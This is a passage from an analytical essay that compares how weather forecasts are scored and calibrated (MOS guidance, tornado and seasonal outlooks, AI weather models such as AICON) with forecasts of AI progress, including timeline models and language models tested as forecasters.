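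The case for bias in who publishes predictions is stronger. AI Impacts has argued that people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to publish a prediction than people who expect it in two centuries. Published predictions would then be earlier on average than the field's opinions, even if every author were sincere. Surveys partly correct for this by asking people who would not have volunteered a date. Respondents also have less of an audience to please, though they have less reason to think hard about their answers.

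Forecasters of catastrophe face the pressure that Nichols described. If a disaster would be bad enough, even a small probability justifies a warning, and a forecaster who wants to be heard may state a higher probability than they believe. Another forecaster with the same belief may state a lower one for fear of sounding like a crank. The forecasters in the 1972 survey also stated probabilities both above and below what they believed, but they had outcomes to correct them.

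Most organisations that score AI forecasts also made or commissioned them. The scores mean little unless they cover comparable questions, and rain forecasters have an advantage here because they have to forecast every day.

Suppose a site asks ten questions on which a forecaster's honest answer is 5% and ten on which it is 50%. Her expected Brier score is 0.0475 on each of the easy questions and 0.25 on each of the hard ones. If she answers all twenty honestly, she should expect an average of about 0.15. If she answers only the easy ones, also honestly, she should expect about a third of that. The Brier score is proper for each question, but she can still improve her average by skipping the hard ones. She can also improve it by waiting. Rain forecasts have a fixed deadline, while on a website someone can often enter a forecast a week before a question settles, when the answer is nearly known.

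Organisers can deal with much of this by comparing two people only on questions both have answered, and by averaging each person's forecasts over the whole time a question was open. Metaculus does something like this when it scores forecasters against others on the same question. But organisers can't do this for predictions made in interviews or essays, and people who make those can drop the subject whenever the evidence turns against them.

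Prizes and rankings bring back a reason to exaggerate. In the earlier example, the forecaster's ten questions will all come out "yes" or all "no", with an even chance of each. If she honestly says 50% each time, her score will be 0.25 whatever happens. If she says 90% each time, it will be either 0.01 or 0.81, which is worse on average. But if all her rivals say 50%, saying 90% gives her an even chance of finishing first, while saying 50% would only tie her with everyone else.

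Public reputation works much like a prize. People remember the person who correctly predicted a surprising trend and forget most of those who predicted a different surprise. A forecaster who exaggerates has a good chance of ranking first on a few dozen questions about one trend, though she would almost certainly fall behind honest forecasters over hundreds of independent questions.

### Scoring without outcomes

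Nobody can pay a forecaster in 2026 according to what happens in 2100. Several researchers have looked for something else to score.

In reciprocal scoring, organisers reward the members of two groups for predicting each other's forecasts. The idea is that if both groups are careful and have the same evidence, each person's best guess at the other group's forecast is their own best estimate of the truth. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues tested this in 2021 on questions whose outcomes could be checked, and found that people rewarded in this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right. They also had two separate teams of skilled forecasters estimate how various policies would affect deaths from Covid-19, and the teams gave similar answers. The persuasion tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions.

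The test on questions with outcomes is good evidence that the method gets people to try. The agreement between the two teams is weaker evidence, because teams of similar people with the same information can make the same mistake.

Nane and Cooke's data show how common shared errors are among experts. They reanalysed a 2018 study in which 20 specialists on ice sheets gave ranges for 16 quantities whose true values the organisers could check. On one question, 18 of the 20 gave a chance of about 5% or less to a value as high as the true one. Most would have done well if they had been scored on predicting one another's answers. Across the whole study, differences between questions explained about 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within a specialist's range, while differences between specialists explained less than 2%.

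Forecasts of AI have already failed in this way. The persuasion tournament's experts gave AI only an 8.6% chance of winning Olympiad gold in 2025. A participant who privately believed 40%, but was paid to predict the experts' forecast, should have written about 9%. After AI won the gold, her Brier score would have been 0.84, worse than the 0.36 she would have received for reporting her own belief. Reciprocal scoring is therefore riskiest when a minority has noticed something the others have missed.

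A method called "surprisingly popular" voting is meant to find that minority. Dražen Prelec and colleagues, who invented it, ask people for their own answer and for what they think others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most people to get it wrong, so "no" is more popular than predicted. In tests on general knowledge, medical images and the prices of artworks, published in 2017, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. It depends on some people knowing the answer and knowing that the others don't. People disagree about whether anyone is in that position on when human-level AI will arrive.

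Organisers can also score people on questions other than the one they want answered. In Roger Cooke's method, specialists give ranges for the unknown quantity and for other quantities from their own field, usually about ten, whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers then give more weight to specialists whose ranges were both narrow and well calibrated. Nane and Cooke's collection contains 49 such studies, with 526 specialists and 6,761 forecasts. The true values cluster at the extreme ends of the specialists' ranges, so overconfidence is common among specialists answering questions about their own subject. That alone is a reason to test forecasters of AI in the same way, which would cost little.

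Ten questions can reveal only large differences between people, although Nane and Cooke say that such differences usually exist. It is harder to tell whether someone who does well on the test questions also does better on the distant one. Giving more weight to the best scorers in the persuasion tournament would have barely changed its estimates of long-run risk, because the scores were almost unrelated to those estimates.

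## Model guidance and the forecaster's own contribution

When the Weather Service scores a forecaster's 30% chance of rain, the score reflects both her judgment and the computer guidance she saw first. Guidance might account for most of her calibration. If so, weather forecasters' record would be weaker evidence about human judgment than people usually assume, and forecasters of AI would need comparable guidance to match that record.

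### From observations to a probability

Guidance starts with numerical weather prediction. A computer divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and estimates the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each by combining the latest observations with its previous short-range forecast. It then uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how those values will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation from each new result until it reaches tomorrow or next week. It can only approximate clouds and other things smaller than a box.

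The output is one figure per box, with no probability attached, and some of its errors recur. A town in a narrow valley, for example, may share a box with the peaks around it. Model output statistics, usually shortened to MOS, corrects such errors by regression. Two Weather Service meteorologists, Harry Glahn and Dale Lowry, introduced the term in 1972, according to Mount Washington Observatory's *KMWN MOS Verification* (2024). The method has three steps:

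1. Collect a few years of one model's past forecasts for one place, season and lead time, along with the weather that followed.
2. Find the formula that best predicts the observed weather from the model's figures.
3. Put the figures from today's model run into the formula.

If the model has usually been three degrees too cold in the valley, the formula adds about three degrees. For rain, the statisticians code each past outcome as 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't, so the formula gives a probability. The average squared error of these probabilities is the Brier score, so ordinary regression, which minimizes that error, picks the formula with the best Brier score on the past cases.

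In Murphy and Winkler's example, a model predicts 80% relative humidity. If rain fell on 70 of the 200 past days with that prediction, the guidance for the next such day is a 35% chance of rain. Sanders would have called this labelling, and a computer with an archive can do it without judgment. Probabilities made this way should be close to calibrated as long as the model keeps making the same errors.

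Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth (2015), in *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts*, report that changes to the main American global model in 2010–11 altered its biases and worsened the MOS forecasts built on it. The Weather Service did not update the MOS formulas until January 2015.

A simpler correction keeps itself up to date. For each place and lead time, the computer stores an estimate of the model's bias and adjusts it after every forecast:

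new bias = (1 − w) × old bias + w × latest error

The Weather Service's national centre for rain forecasts corrected temperature forecasts using a running average of the model's errors, in which each new error had a weight of w = 0.02. If a model has been 2 degrees too warm on average and is 5 degrees too warm today, the average rises to 2.06 degrees, and the computer subtracts that from the next forecast. Errors from 34 days ago count about half as much as today's.

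Ensembles account for some days being harder to predict than others. Forecasting centres run a model many times (about fifty at the European centre) from slightly different starting conditions, all compatible with the observations. If 15 of 50 runs produce rain, the raw probability is 30%. The runs stay close together on a settled day and spread out on a changeable one. The raw spread is usually too narrow because the runs share the model's faults, so statisticians also correct it against past outcomes.

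### Forecasts before and after seeing guidance

Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, tested how guidance affected forecasters' probabilities when MOS was new. Between December 1972 and March 1973, nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle wrote down probabilities of rain after studying everything except the MOS forecast. They then looked at the MOS forecast and wrote down probabilities again. The Great Falls forecasters covered five places and the Seattle forecasters covered two.

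| | Great Falls | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 2,646 | 946 |
| Forecasters' average before seeing guidance | 19.8% | 34.9% |
| Average of the guidance | 18.4% | 42.8% |
| Forecasters' average after seeing guidance | 19.8% | 35.1% |
| How often rain or snow fell | 12.1% | 28.3% |

The forecasters moved their probabilities only about a fifth of the way towards the guidance, 18% in Great Falls and 20% in Seattle. A forecaster who had written 30% and then saw guidance of 50% would typically have settled on about 34%. Their scores were almost identical before and after they saw the guidance.

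In Seattle the forecasters were right not to move further toward the guidance. When it gave a probability of 80% or more, rain fell only 54% of the time. Murphy and Winkler note that the method did not yet fully allow for mountains and other local effects, which matter a great deal in both areas. In Great Falls the guidance and the forecasters had similar scores, though Murphy and Winkler put the guidance slightly ahead. Sanders had found that the average of two comparable forecasts beats the better of them, so the Great Falls forecasters probably gave the guidance too little weight. The two offices gave it about the same weight although it was much worse in Seattle, which suggests that nobody yet had a record of its performance.

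The design probably understates how much guidance influences forecasters in ordinary work, because the forecasters saw it only after they had made up their minds and had seen other information that depended on the same numerical model.

The table also shows that experienced forecasters could be poorly calibrated. In both offices they forecast rain too often. In Great Falls, rain followed their final 10% forecasts about 2% of the time and their 60% forecasts 41% of the time. In the same winter, the St. Louis forecasters, who worked in flatter country, were nearly perfect on average.

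People didn't need MOS to become calibrated. The Salt Lake City forecasters of the early 1960s and the Denver and Milwaukee forecasters who chose their own temperature ranges were well calibrated with no probabilities in their guidance. But they all had maps from numerical models, so their results don't show what people could do unaided.

### Official forecasts against the statistics

Guidance improved much faster than forecasters did. One easy improvement was to average the MOS forecasts from several models into what meteorologists call consensus MOS. Vislocky and Fritsch reported in 1997 that a forecast of this kind beat 97% of the entrants in a national college forecasting contest.

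Mass and Baars (2005), in *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts*, compared official temperature and rain forecasts at 29 places across the United States with MOS from single models, consensus MOS, and a version that weighted each model by its recent performance. The consensus matched or beat the official forecasts at nearly all the places on most measures, and the weighted version did better still. The professional forecasters did best, relative to the guidance, on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal.

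Huntemann and colleagues tested calibration more directly by comparing official rain probabilities at 79 stations with two MOS forecasts from September 2012 to September 2014. One MOS forecast was based on the American global model and the other on the European centre's model. Forecasters did not yet have the European version as a regular product.

| Rain probabilities, 2012–14 | Accuracy | Calibration |
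|---|---|---|
| MOS from the European model | best | very good |
| Official forecasts | middle | high probabilities too low |
| MOS from the American model | worst | high probabilities too low |

The official forecasts and the American MOS erred in the same direction, and Bickel and colleagues had found a similar error in the official warm-season forecasts of 2009 and 2010. Forecasters may have picked up some of this error from their guidance, although their own timid rounding would look much the same. Either way, a regression formula was better calibrated than the professionals, though it had the advantage of a better model.

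The three researchers worked for the Weather Service laboratory that produces MOS, and one feature of their comparison favoured MOS. They read the official forecasts off a five-kilometre grid. Ruth, Glahn and colleagues (2009) had concluded in *The Performance of MOS in the Digital Age* that this puts the official forecast at a disadvantage, especially in mountains. The grid might explain a small gap in accuracy, but it is less obvious how it would make high probabilities of rain too low.

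Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, had the opposite interest, since they worked at the national centre whose forecasters they were judging. Those forecasters draw maps of how much rain will fall. The researchers judged the maps by their threat score, which is hits as a share of all events forecast or observed. It was the first of the measures Gilbert proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts, and the centre reports it to Congress.

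In one-day-ahead forecasts of an inch of rain in a day, forecasters beat the two main American models by 20 to 40% over two decades and the European model by 5 to 15% between 2008 and 2012. The American global model's score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, and at that rate it would have needed about 13 more years to reach the level forecasters had already attained. These comparisons used uncorrected single runs of the models. Novak and colleagues also compared forecasters with a bias-corrected ensemble, which forecasters could see about an hour before their deadline. They found no statistically significant difference in 2012 for either one or three inches of rain.

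The forecasters' yearly scores also rose and fell with the models' scores, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.88 for the two American models. Some of that correlation is due to the weather, because a year of large, slow storms is easier for both forecasters and models to predict. But the forecasters' scores doubled over fifty years, and Novak and colleagues attribute that improvement directly to better models.

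Forecasters still improved on the guidance in particular circumstances. When forecasters at the centre changed a MOS temperature by 8°F or more, they generally improved it a lot. They presumably made these changes on days when the guidance looked plainly wrong, so the result doesn't mean that larger changes are better in general. In Franklin's *2005 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (2006), official forecasts of hurricane tracks consistently beat the individual physical models and much of the consensus guidance. The Australian forecasters who adjusted extreme heat forecasts during the Black Summer also improved on the guidance.

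The source of forecasters' calibration has changed over time. In the 1960s and 1970s, forecasters reached good calibration on some tasks with rough guidance that contained no probabilities. By 2012, a formula could do at least as well on ordinary rain. Offices that have started from the National Blend of Models since 2025 begin with a corrected probability, and the forecaster's part in its calibration is mostly to avoid making it worse.

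### Weather models that learn from data

Since 2025, national weather services have also been using neural networks, which forecast the weather without solving the equations of physics. Engineers train them on many years of past weather to predict each state of the atmosphere from the ones before it. Training takes a lot of computing, but each forecast then takes very little.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation in February 2025. An ensemble version followed in July. The centre reported gains of up to 20% over physical models on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks for the single forecast and surface temperature for the ensemble.

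Germany's weather service began running its own model, AICON, around the clock in September 2025 and made it fully operational on 2 March 2026. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *AICON* and compare it with ICON, the service's physical model. AICON predicts the atmosphere three hours ahead from its current state and its state three hours earlier, then uses its own predictions as input to forecast further ahead. Both models have 13-kilometre grids. In forecasts for the first few days ahead, AICON was more accurate for most surface measurements, especially in the summer of 2025. It was worse at surface pressure beyond about two days. The two were about equally accurate for rainfall, though AICON was slightly better at daily totals one and two days ahead.

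For months before the launch, the service's forecasters compared AICON with other models almost every day, mainly on rain, temperature, wind and pressure over Germany and central Europe up to three days ahead. They judged its quality very similar to ICON's and found it useful in daily work, but it tended to underestimate strong winds and produce smoother maps. Göcke and colleagues give no figures for these judgments, but they illustrate the underestimated winds with Typhoon Sinlaku, a category 5 storm in April 2026. AICON forecast the storm's track better than ICON on 9 and 10 April and worse on the next two days, when the typhoon was strengthening rapidly. It forecast too weak a storm throughout.

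The smoothness comes partly from the score used in training. Suppose the wind tomorrow will be either 20 or 80 km/h, with equal probability. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 50 km/h, even though that speed will not occur. Networks trained on squared error learn to forecast such averages wherever the outcome is uncertain, so they flatten extremes. The German team saw this in a trial version trained to do well over a full day instead of three hours. It beat ICON on most measurements in the upper air over the northern hemisphere and the tropics, but it blurred features smaller than about 1,000 kilometres, so the team gave up the better scores to keep the detail.

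The European centre avoided much of this problem by training its ensemble with a proper score for whole probability distributions, equivalent to the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. The network then scores best when some runs forecast 20 km/h and others 80 km/h.

AICON, an AI weather model, still depends on the physics-based ICON system. Göcke and colleagues trained it on ICON's reconstruction of past weather from observations, and each AICON forecast starts from ICON's estimate of current conditions.

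### What forecasters practise on when guidance is good

Better guidance takes away some of the practice that forecasters learn from. If a forecaster leaves the automated 30% unchanged, she can learn something about the guidance from the outcome, but hardly anything about her own judgment. If she writes 600 rain probabilities a year and changes one in twenty, she has 30 forecasts a year of her own. In the earlier example, reliably detecting a ten-point error took about 140 forecasts at a single probability, so she would need nearly five years even if she always changed the number to the same value. Her changes will also be mostly for unusual weather, where cases are few and unlike one another.

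Automation also takes over tasks that forecasters do well. Loveday and colleagues found that Australian forecasters were improving the automated wind forecasts for high mountain peaks. They interviewed the forecasters about their technique, programmed a similar one, and tested it on the summer of 2017–18. The program had smaller errors than the forecasters five to seven days ahead. The Bureau of Meteorology adopted it, and the forecasters spent the time saved on other work. This was good for the public, but it gave new forecasters fewer chances to learn the technique.

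Forecasters can replace some of the lost practice. On Mount Washington in New Hampshire, the observatory's staff worked out which weather situations produced the largest errors in each version of MOS. They turned the results into guidelines that give new forecasters some of what they would otherwise need years of experience to learn. Offices could also repeat Murphy and Winkler's procedure and have forecasters write down a number before they see the guidance. That would give each person a record separate from the computer's, but it would add work to every shift.

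### What forecasters of AI have instead

In AI forecasting, the nearest counterpart to model guidance is extrapolating trends in test scores or task lengths. Compute-based models are more elaborate. The best known comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system able to transform the economy, using comparisons with biology that ranged from about 10²⁴ operations (the learning in one human lifetime) to about 10⁴¹ (all of evolution). She projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the money available, and used these to estimate when somebody could afford each amount. Her median date for such a system was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

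The AI Futures Project's timelines model extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, sets a length at which AI could take over coding, and adds a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the share of runs that reach a milestone by a given year becomes its probability. Weather ensembles work in much the same way, but meteorologists have checked the spread of their ensembles against thousands of outcomes and widened it where necessary, while the spread of the timelines model comes from its developers' opinions about the inputs.

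| | Tested on past cases | How often issued | Scored against a simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output statistics | On years of forecasts for each place | At least twice a day | Routinely, against climatology and other guidance |
| Trend extrapolation for AI | Possible, on a few years of data | At any time | It is the baseline |
| Compute-based models | Only the inputs, such as spending | Every few years | No |
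| AI Futures timelines model | Only the inputs and early steps | A few times a year | Not routinely |

The difference is greatest in testing on past cases. MOS needs a record of past forecasts and their outcomes. For AI test scores, the outcomes are known, and someone could fit a formula that predicts next year's scores from this year's scores and the growth in computing power. Transformative AI has not arrived, so there are no outcomes to fit, and no regression can narrow Cotra's estimates of the necessary computation, which span 17 powers of ten.

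When a model's forecasts can't be checked against outcomes, its assumptions can decide its answer without anyone noticing. In the earlier example of accelerating progress, where each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 780 days. If today's systems could only manage tasks a millionth as long, they would need twenty more doublings, and thirty doublings take about 1,150 days. So a millionfold error in the starting point changes the date by only about a year. A weather model whose forecasts responded so little to observations would fail within a week of testing. In 2025 the blogger titotal made this kind of criticism of the accelerating curves in the first version of the AI Futures model. The AI Futures Project has since rebuilt its model, and the new version put the automation of coding several years later than the first one had.

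Weather models issue forecasts several times a day, so their users also learn how steady those forecasts are. Göcke and colleagues measured this with a "flip-flop" index, which adds up the increases in error between successive forecasts for the same hour. AICON was much steadier than ICON by this measure. Nobody can calculate this index for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because the outcome is unknown, but it is possible to check whether forecasters' revisions are predictable. A forecaster with coherent probabilities should not be able to predict the direction of her own next revision. If a group's dates move earlier at nine updates out of ten, its members have been reacting too slowly to the evidence. The check needs many updates, and most AI timeline models have had only two or three.

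Baselines are the easiest of the three to fix. Persistence, the assumption that nothing changes, takes almost no work to calculate. For SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, it would have missed by 2.5 points, while *AI 2027* missed by 10.5. For OpenAI's revenue, the scenario was close and persistence would have been far off, because revenue grew very fast that year. Scenario writers could publish a comparison of every prediction with persistence and with a simple trend line like the persuasion tournament's.

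### Language models as forecasters

Language models can now produce the forecasts themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them with ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024. It regularly generates new questions, some from forecasting platforms and prediction markets and the rest from data series such as economic statistics. Every question is about the future when the model answers it. A language model may have read the answers to questions about the past, so tests on past cases are much less trustworthy for it than for MOS.

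In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model then on the list. Extrapolating from the models' rate of improvement, it projected that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

Some entries in ForecastBench see the current crowd probability before they answer, as a weather forecaster sees guidance. A model that copies the crowd will score about as well as the crowd. Such an entry can be useful in practice, but its score mostly measures other people's judgment. A fair test would record the model's own probability before showing it the crowd's, just as Murphy and Winkler recorded their forecasters' probabilities before they saw the guidance.

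Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and automated systems answer the same questions. An entry from the British company Mantic finished eighth in the summer of 2025, and in 2026 an AI system won a seasonal cup for the first time. A cup has hundreds of entrants but covers only a few dozen questions over several months, so luck strongly affects who comes first, and bold probabilities improve an entrant's chance of ranking first. But luck is a poor explanation for automated systems repeatedly finishing near the top.

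Neither result shows that language models forecast AI progress well. Both contests mix questions on many subjects, and a good average score can hide poor performance on one of them, as it does for Metaculus's human forecasters, who did worse on AI than on other topics. A language model's knowledge of the best current AI systems will also be out of date unless it searches for news, because its training data stop at some date and the field changes within months. Much of its training text about the future of AI was written by people who underestimated the pace of progress. Different models are trained on largely the same text, so averaging their forecasts may remove less error than averaging the forecasts of independent people.

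Language models, however, are cheap to run, and the same system could give probabilities for a thousand AI questions every week, with its version number recorded. No panel of experts would agree to do that. The system would soon have far more forecasts with known outcomes than any human forecaster of AI, and its makers could use them to correct its probabilities by regression, as the Weather Service does with its models. But a thousand questions that depend on one trend amount to only a handful of independent ones, so the correction would be reliable only if the trend held the following year.

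## Rare and distant events

Rain falls in roughly one 12-hour period in five, and the forecaster soon learns whether it fell. Meteorologists also forecast tornadoes, which are rare in most places, and the average weather of whole seasons, which they can't check for months. These meteorologists have similar training to rain forecasters and work in the same service, so any difference in their records is more likely to come from the events than from the people. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are more like these forecasts than like rain forecasts, because people make them decades ahead about something that has never happened.

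### Tornadoes in a watch area

In experiments that Murphy and Winkler published in 1982, severe-storm forecasters tended to overestimate the probability of tornadoes. Vescio and Thompson, who worked at the Storm Prediction Center, report a better result in *Subjective Tornado Probability Forecasts in Severe Weather Watches*. The centre, which handles severe storms for the Weather Service, issues a "watch" when conditions over a wide area favour tornadoes or severe thunderstorms in the next few hours.

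During 1997 and 1998 the two forecasters wrote down the probability of at least one tornado in the area just before each of 166 watches went out. They chose from six values: 1, 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95%. They chose 50% most often, for 68 watches, and a tornado occurred in 47% of those. Their calibration error over all the watches was 0.004, a typical gap of about six percentage points between the forecast probability and how often tornadoes occurred.

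The tornado forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. Since 63 of the 166 watches contained a tornado, always forecasting that base rate would have scored about 0.235, so the forecasts' skill relative to the base rate was about 19%. The Weather Service's warm-season rain forecasts had almost twice that skill a day ahead.

The forecasters gave a probability of 50% 68 times, too few to reliably detect an error of ten percentage points. They also wrote probabilities only when they had time after their required work, so the busiest shifts may be missing from the sample.

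They were much less successful at forecasting how strong the tornadoes would be. They expected a strong tornado in 52 watches, and one occurred in 8 of them. In the other 114, where they expected at most a weak one, a strong tornado occurred twice. A strong tornado was therefore about nine times as likely when they forecast one, but those forecasts still came true only 15% of the time. Part of the problem is that meteorologists rate a tornado by the damage it does, so a powerful one that crosses empty fields gets the lowest rating.

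### Two per cent and five per cent

A tornado somewhere in a watch area isn't a rare event, because the typical watch covered 25,000 square miles, about the size of West Virginia, and forecasters had already picked out the area as dangerous. The Storm Prediction Center's daily outlooks deal with much smaller chances. The centre describes the figures as forecasters' own estimates of the chance of at least one event within 25 miles of a point. For tornadoes, the most common figures are 2% and 5%.

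Few people have a feel for the difference between those two numbers, so the centre helped its forecasters. Kay and Brooks describe the method in *Verification of Probabilistic Severe Storm Forecasts at the SPC*. For more than 20 years forecasters had drawn areas of "slight", "moderate" and "high" risk on their maps. Kay and Brooks compared five years of these maps with the storm reports and measured how much of each area had a tornado nearby. Using the coverage on a busier than average day (the 75th percentile), they got about 2% for slight risk, 5% for moderate and 15% for high. So when forecasters began issuing experimental probabilities in March 1999, they still had to do what Sanders called sorting, but for the labelling they had a table that converted the categories they already knew into probabilities.

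Kay and Brooks wrote that over the next ten months the forecasters "learned quite rapidly" to express their uncertainty. The forecasters' lowest probabilities were slightly too low, and those of 15% and above were too high. But there is much less evidence about the highest probabilities. The forecasters gave a 2% chance of a tornado to 7,834 map squares, a 25% chance to 248, and a 35% chance to 21. Those 21 squares cover about as much ground as two watches, so one outbreak could account for all of them.

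In a later and longer test, *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher scored all 2,922 same-day outlooks from 2009 to 2016. Tornado forecasts had less skill than forecasts of hail or damaging wind, and the probabilities were consistently too low. Skill was highest on the central and northern Great Plains and in the Midwest. In the West, southern Texas and the Atlantic Southeast it was often negative, meaning users there would have done better with the base rate. Among the most severe events, forecasts of significant tornadoes had the most skill and forecasts of significant wind had almost none.

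The researchers found no trend in skill from year to year, although these forecasters work with outcomes and an archive of reports every day. Skill has improved over longer periods. *Utility of Objective Verification Metrics during the 2013 HWT Spring Forecasting Experiment* (Melick, Jirak and colleagues, 2013) cites an analysis of the centre's slight-risk areas from 1973 to 2011, which found little or no skill until the mid-1990s and a steady rise afterwards. Ostby's *Improved Accuracy in Severe Storm Forecasting by the Severe Local Storms Unit* describes large gains over the 25 years to the late 1990s, as forecasters got better tools and moved from rules of thumb to an approach based on physics. Eight years may be too few to show a trend when tornado seasons differ so much. But the pattern fits the evidence on rain, where forecasters gained skill from better information about the atmosphere,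 and scores mostly corrected how they used the probability scale.

Skill is hard to define for rare events. The usual reference forecast is the base rate, which for a tornado near a given point on a given day is so close to zero that Kay and Brooks thought it of little use. They instead compared forecasters with a "practically perfect" forecast, which a computer makes after the event by smoothing the storm reports into probabilities. Nobody can beat it, so it serves as an upper limit. In the 2013 experiment, two teams forecast severe weather on 24 days and saw their scores the next day. At the best threshold, their forecasts had a threat score (hits as a share of all events forecast or observed) of just under 0.3, and the practically perfect forecast scored a little over 0.45. Judging the teams against a perfect score of 1 would have made them look much worse than they were.

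### Warnings and the forecasts nobody counts

Local offices issue a tornado *warning* when a tornado is under way or seems about to form. Between 1986 and 2003, the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from about 30% to more than 75%, and the average notice rose from about 5 minutes to more than 12. During those years the Weather Service installed Doppler radars, which show rotation inside a storm, though warnings had begun to improve before the radars arrived.

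False alarms fell much less, with the published scores implying that about four warnings in five had no tornado in 1986 and about three in four in 2003. Harold Brooks and James Correia reported in 2018 that the share of tornadoes with a warning had dropped again after about 2011, apparently because offices were trying to issue fewer false alarms. A forecaster can catch more tornadoes by warning more readily, so neither the share of tornadoes warned nor the share of false alarms alone measures how well she tells dangerous storms from harmless ones.

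The threat score combines the detection rate and the false alarm ratio. For tornado warnings, it rose from about 0.13 in 1986 to 0.23 in 2003. Finley's 1884 forecasts also scored about 0.23, but forecasters have made progress since then and now do a harder task. Finley forecast for large districts, while a modern warning covers a single storm for less than an hour. Like raw Brier scores, threat scores can't be compared across different tasks.

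All of these measures leave out the occasions when forecasters rightly issued no warning, which makes sense because quiet days would swamp the other results. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* mentions that some of Finley's districts had 100% accuracy for three months. But without those occasions, nobody can work out how often forecasters warn when there is no tornado, and that rate depends on what counts as an occasion.

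Suppose an office issues 100 warnings in a year, 25 of them followed by a tornado, and misses another 8 tornadoes. If it counts only threatening storms, one in ten of which produces a tornado, there were 297 tornado-free occasions, and it gave a false alarm on 25% of them. If it counts every hour in each of its 20 counties, there were about 175,000 tornado-free occasions, and it gave a false alarm on 0.04% of them. Peirce's measure, which subtracts the false alarm rate from the share of tornadoes the office warned of, would be 0.51 on the first count and 0.76 on the second, for the same warnings.

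The record of tornadoes is uneven too. In *Comparing Historic Preliminary SPC Tornado Storm Reports*, Carlson, Brooks and colleagues compared preliminary tornado reports with the final number that offices confirmed, because inconsistent reporting had made the early counts unreliable. Forecasters also look better than they are because offices search harder for damage where they have issued a warning, and because a weak tornado in a thinly populated area may leave no trace that anyone finds.

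People who forecast that AI will *not* cause a catastrophe have the same counting problem. They have been right so far, but it is unclear how many correct forecasts that makes. It could be one a year, or one for each new system a company has released.

### Seasons ahead

Seasonal forecasters have plenty of data on past seasons but wait months for each outcome. Since December 1994 the Weather Service's Climate Prediction Center has issued maps each month for 13 overlapping three-month seasons, the last of which begins about a year ahead. For each of 102 areas, forecasters divide 100% among three outcomes, such as cool, near normal and warm. Each outcome occurred in one third of the years from 1961 to 1990, so someone with no information would give 33% to each.

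Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, compared the first four years of forecasts with what followed. His figures for the nearest seasons are these:

| Outcome for the season | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 35% | 49% |
| Cool | 32% | 25% |
| Wet | 34% | 47% |
| Dry | 33% | 24% |

On average, the forecasters' probabilities stayed close to one third, but the years 1995 to 1998 were warmer and wetter than the reference period. The forecasters evidently did not anticipate this, so their skill was very low.

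The temperature forecasts were still informative. When forecasters raised the probability of a warm season by 10 points, warm seasons were about 18 points more common. The forecasters were underconfident and could have moved their probabilities much further from one third. They were overconfident about monthly rain and snow, where a 10-point rise in the probability of a wet month went with a rise of only about 4 points in the frequency of wet months. Their dry-season forecasts more than three months ahead were useless, because dry seasons were if anything less common where forecasters thought them more likely.

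Four years of maps for 102 areas provide limited independent data, because a map usually has three or fewer large features and successive seasons overlap. The period also included one very strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts weather across North America. Wilks worked out formulas that would have corrected the errors after the fact, but they would improve later forecasts only if those had the same faults.

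In 2012, Peitao Peng and colleagues checked 15 years of these outlooks at the shortest lead time. The forecasters had by then picked up the warming trend but still considerably underestimated it. Apart from that, and some slight overconfidence about precipitation, their probabilities agreed fairly well with how often the outcomes occurred. This was largely because they kept their probabilities near one third, which disappointed some users but reflected how little anyone knew. The early error resembles one made by the persuasion tournament's participants, who in 2022 expected AI test scores to rise more slowly than they did. In both cases forecasters knew the past well but gave it too much weight after conditions had changed.

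### Borrowing practice from other cases

A meteorologist at one office might see a strong tornado once in several years, which is too rarely to learn from her own forecast scores. Meteorologists have found several ways to make up for this lack of practice.

The area around a given town has probably never had a tornado on 16 May, but that doesn't make the chance zero. The storm centre's climatology therefore counts reports from the surrounding region and weeks, with less weight for those further away in distance or time. At the settings Kay and Brooks describe, a report 120 km from the town counts about 60% as much as one in the town, and a report 240 km away about 14%. In *Daily probabilities of severe thunderstorms in the United States*, Brooks, Kay and colleagues (2000) describe a trade-off in choosing which years to include. A longer record has more storms, but the way people collected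 reports changed over time, so a shorter, more uniform record may be better.

Forecasters also use conditional frequencies to break a rare event into less rare steps. The chance of a tornado is the chance of a thunderstorm multiplied by the chance that a thunderstorm in such conditions produces a tornado. If these are 40% and 5%, the chance of a tornado is 2%. Forecasters get frequent practice on the first step and can take the second from an archive. *Simulating Tornado Probability and Tornado Wind Speed Based on Statistical Models*, by Cohen, Cohen and colleagues, covers the last step before a warning, using a regression to estimate the probability of a tornado from the rotation shown on radar.

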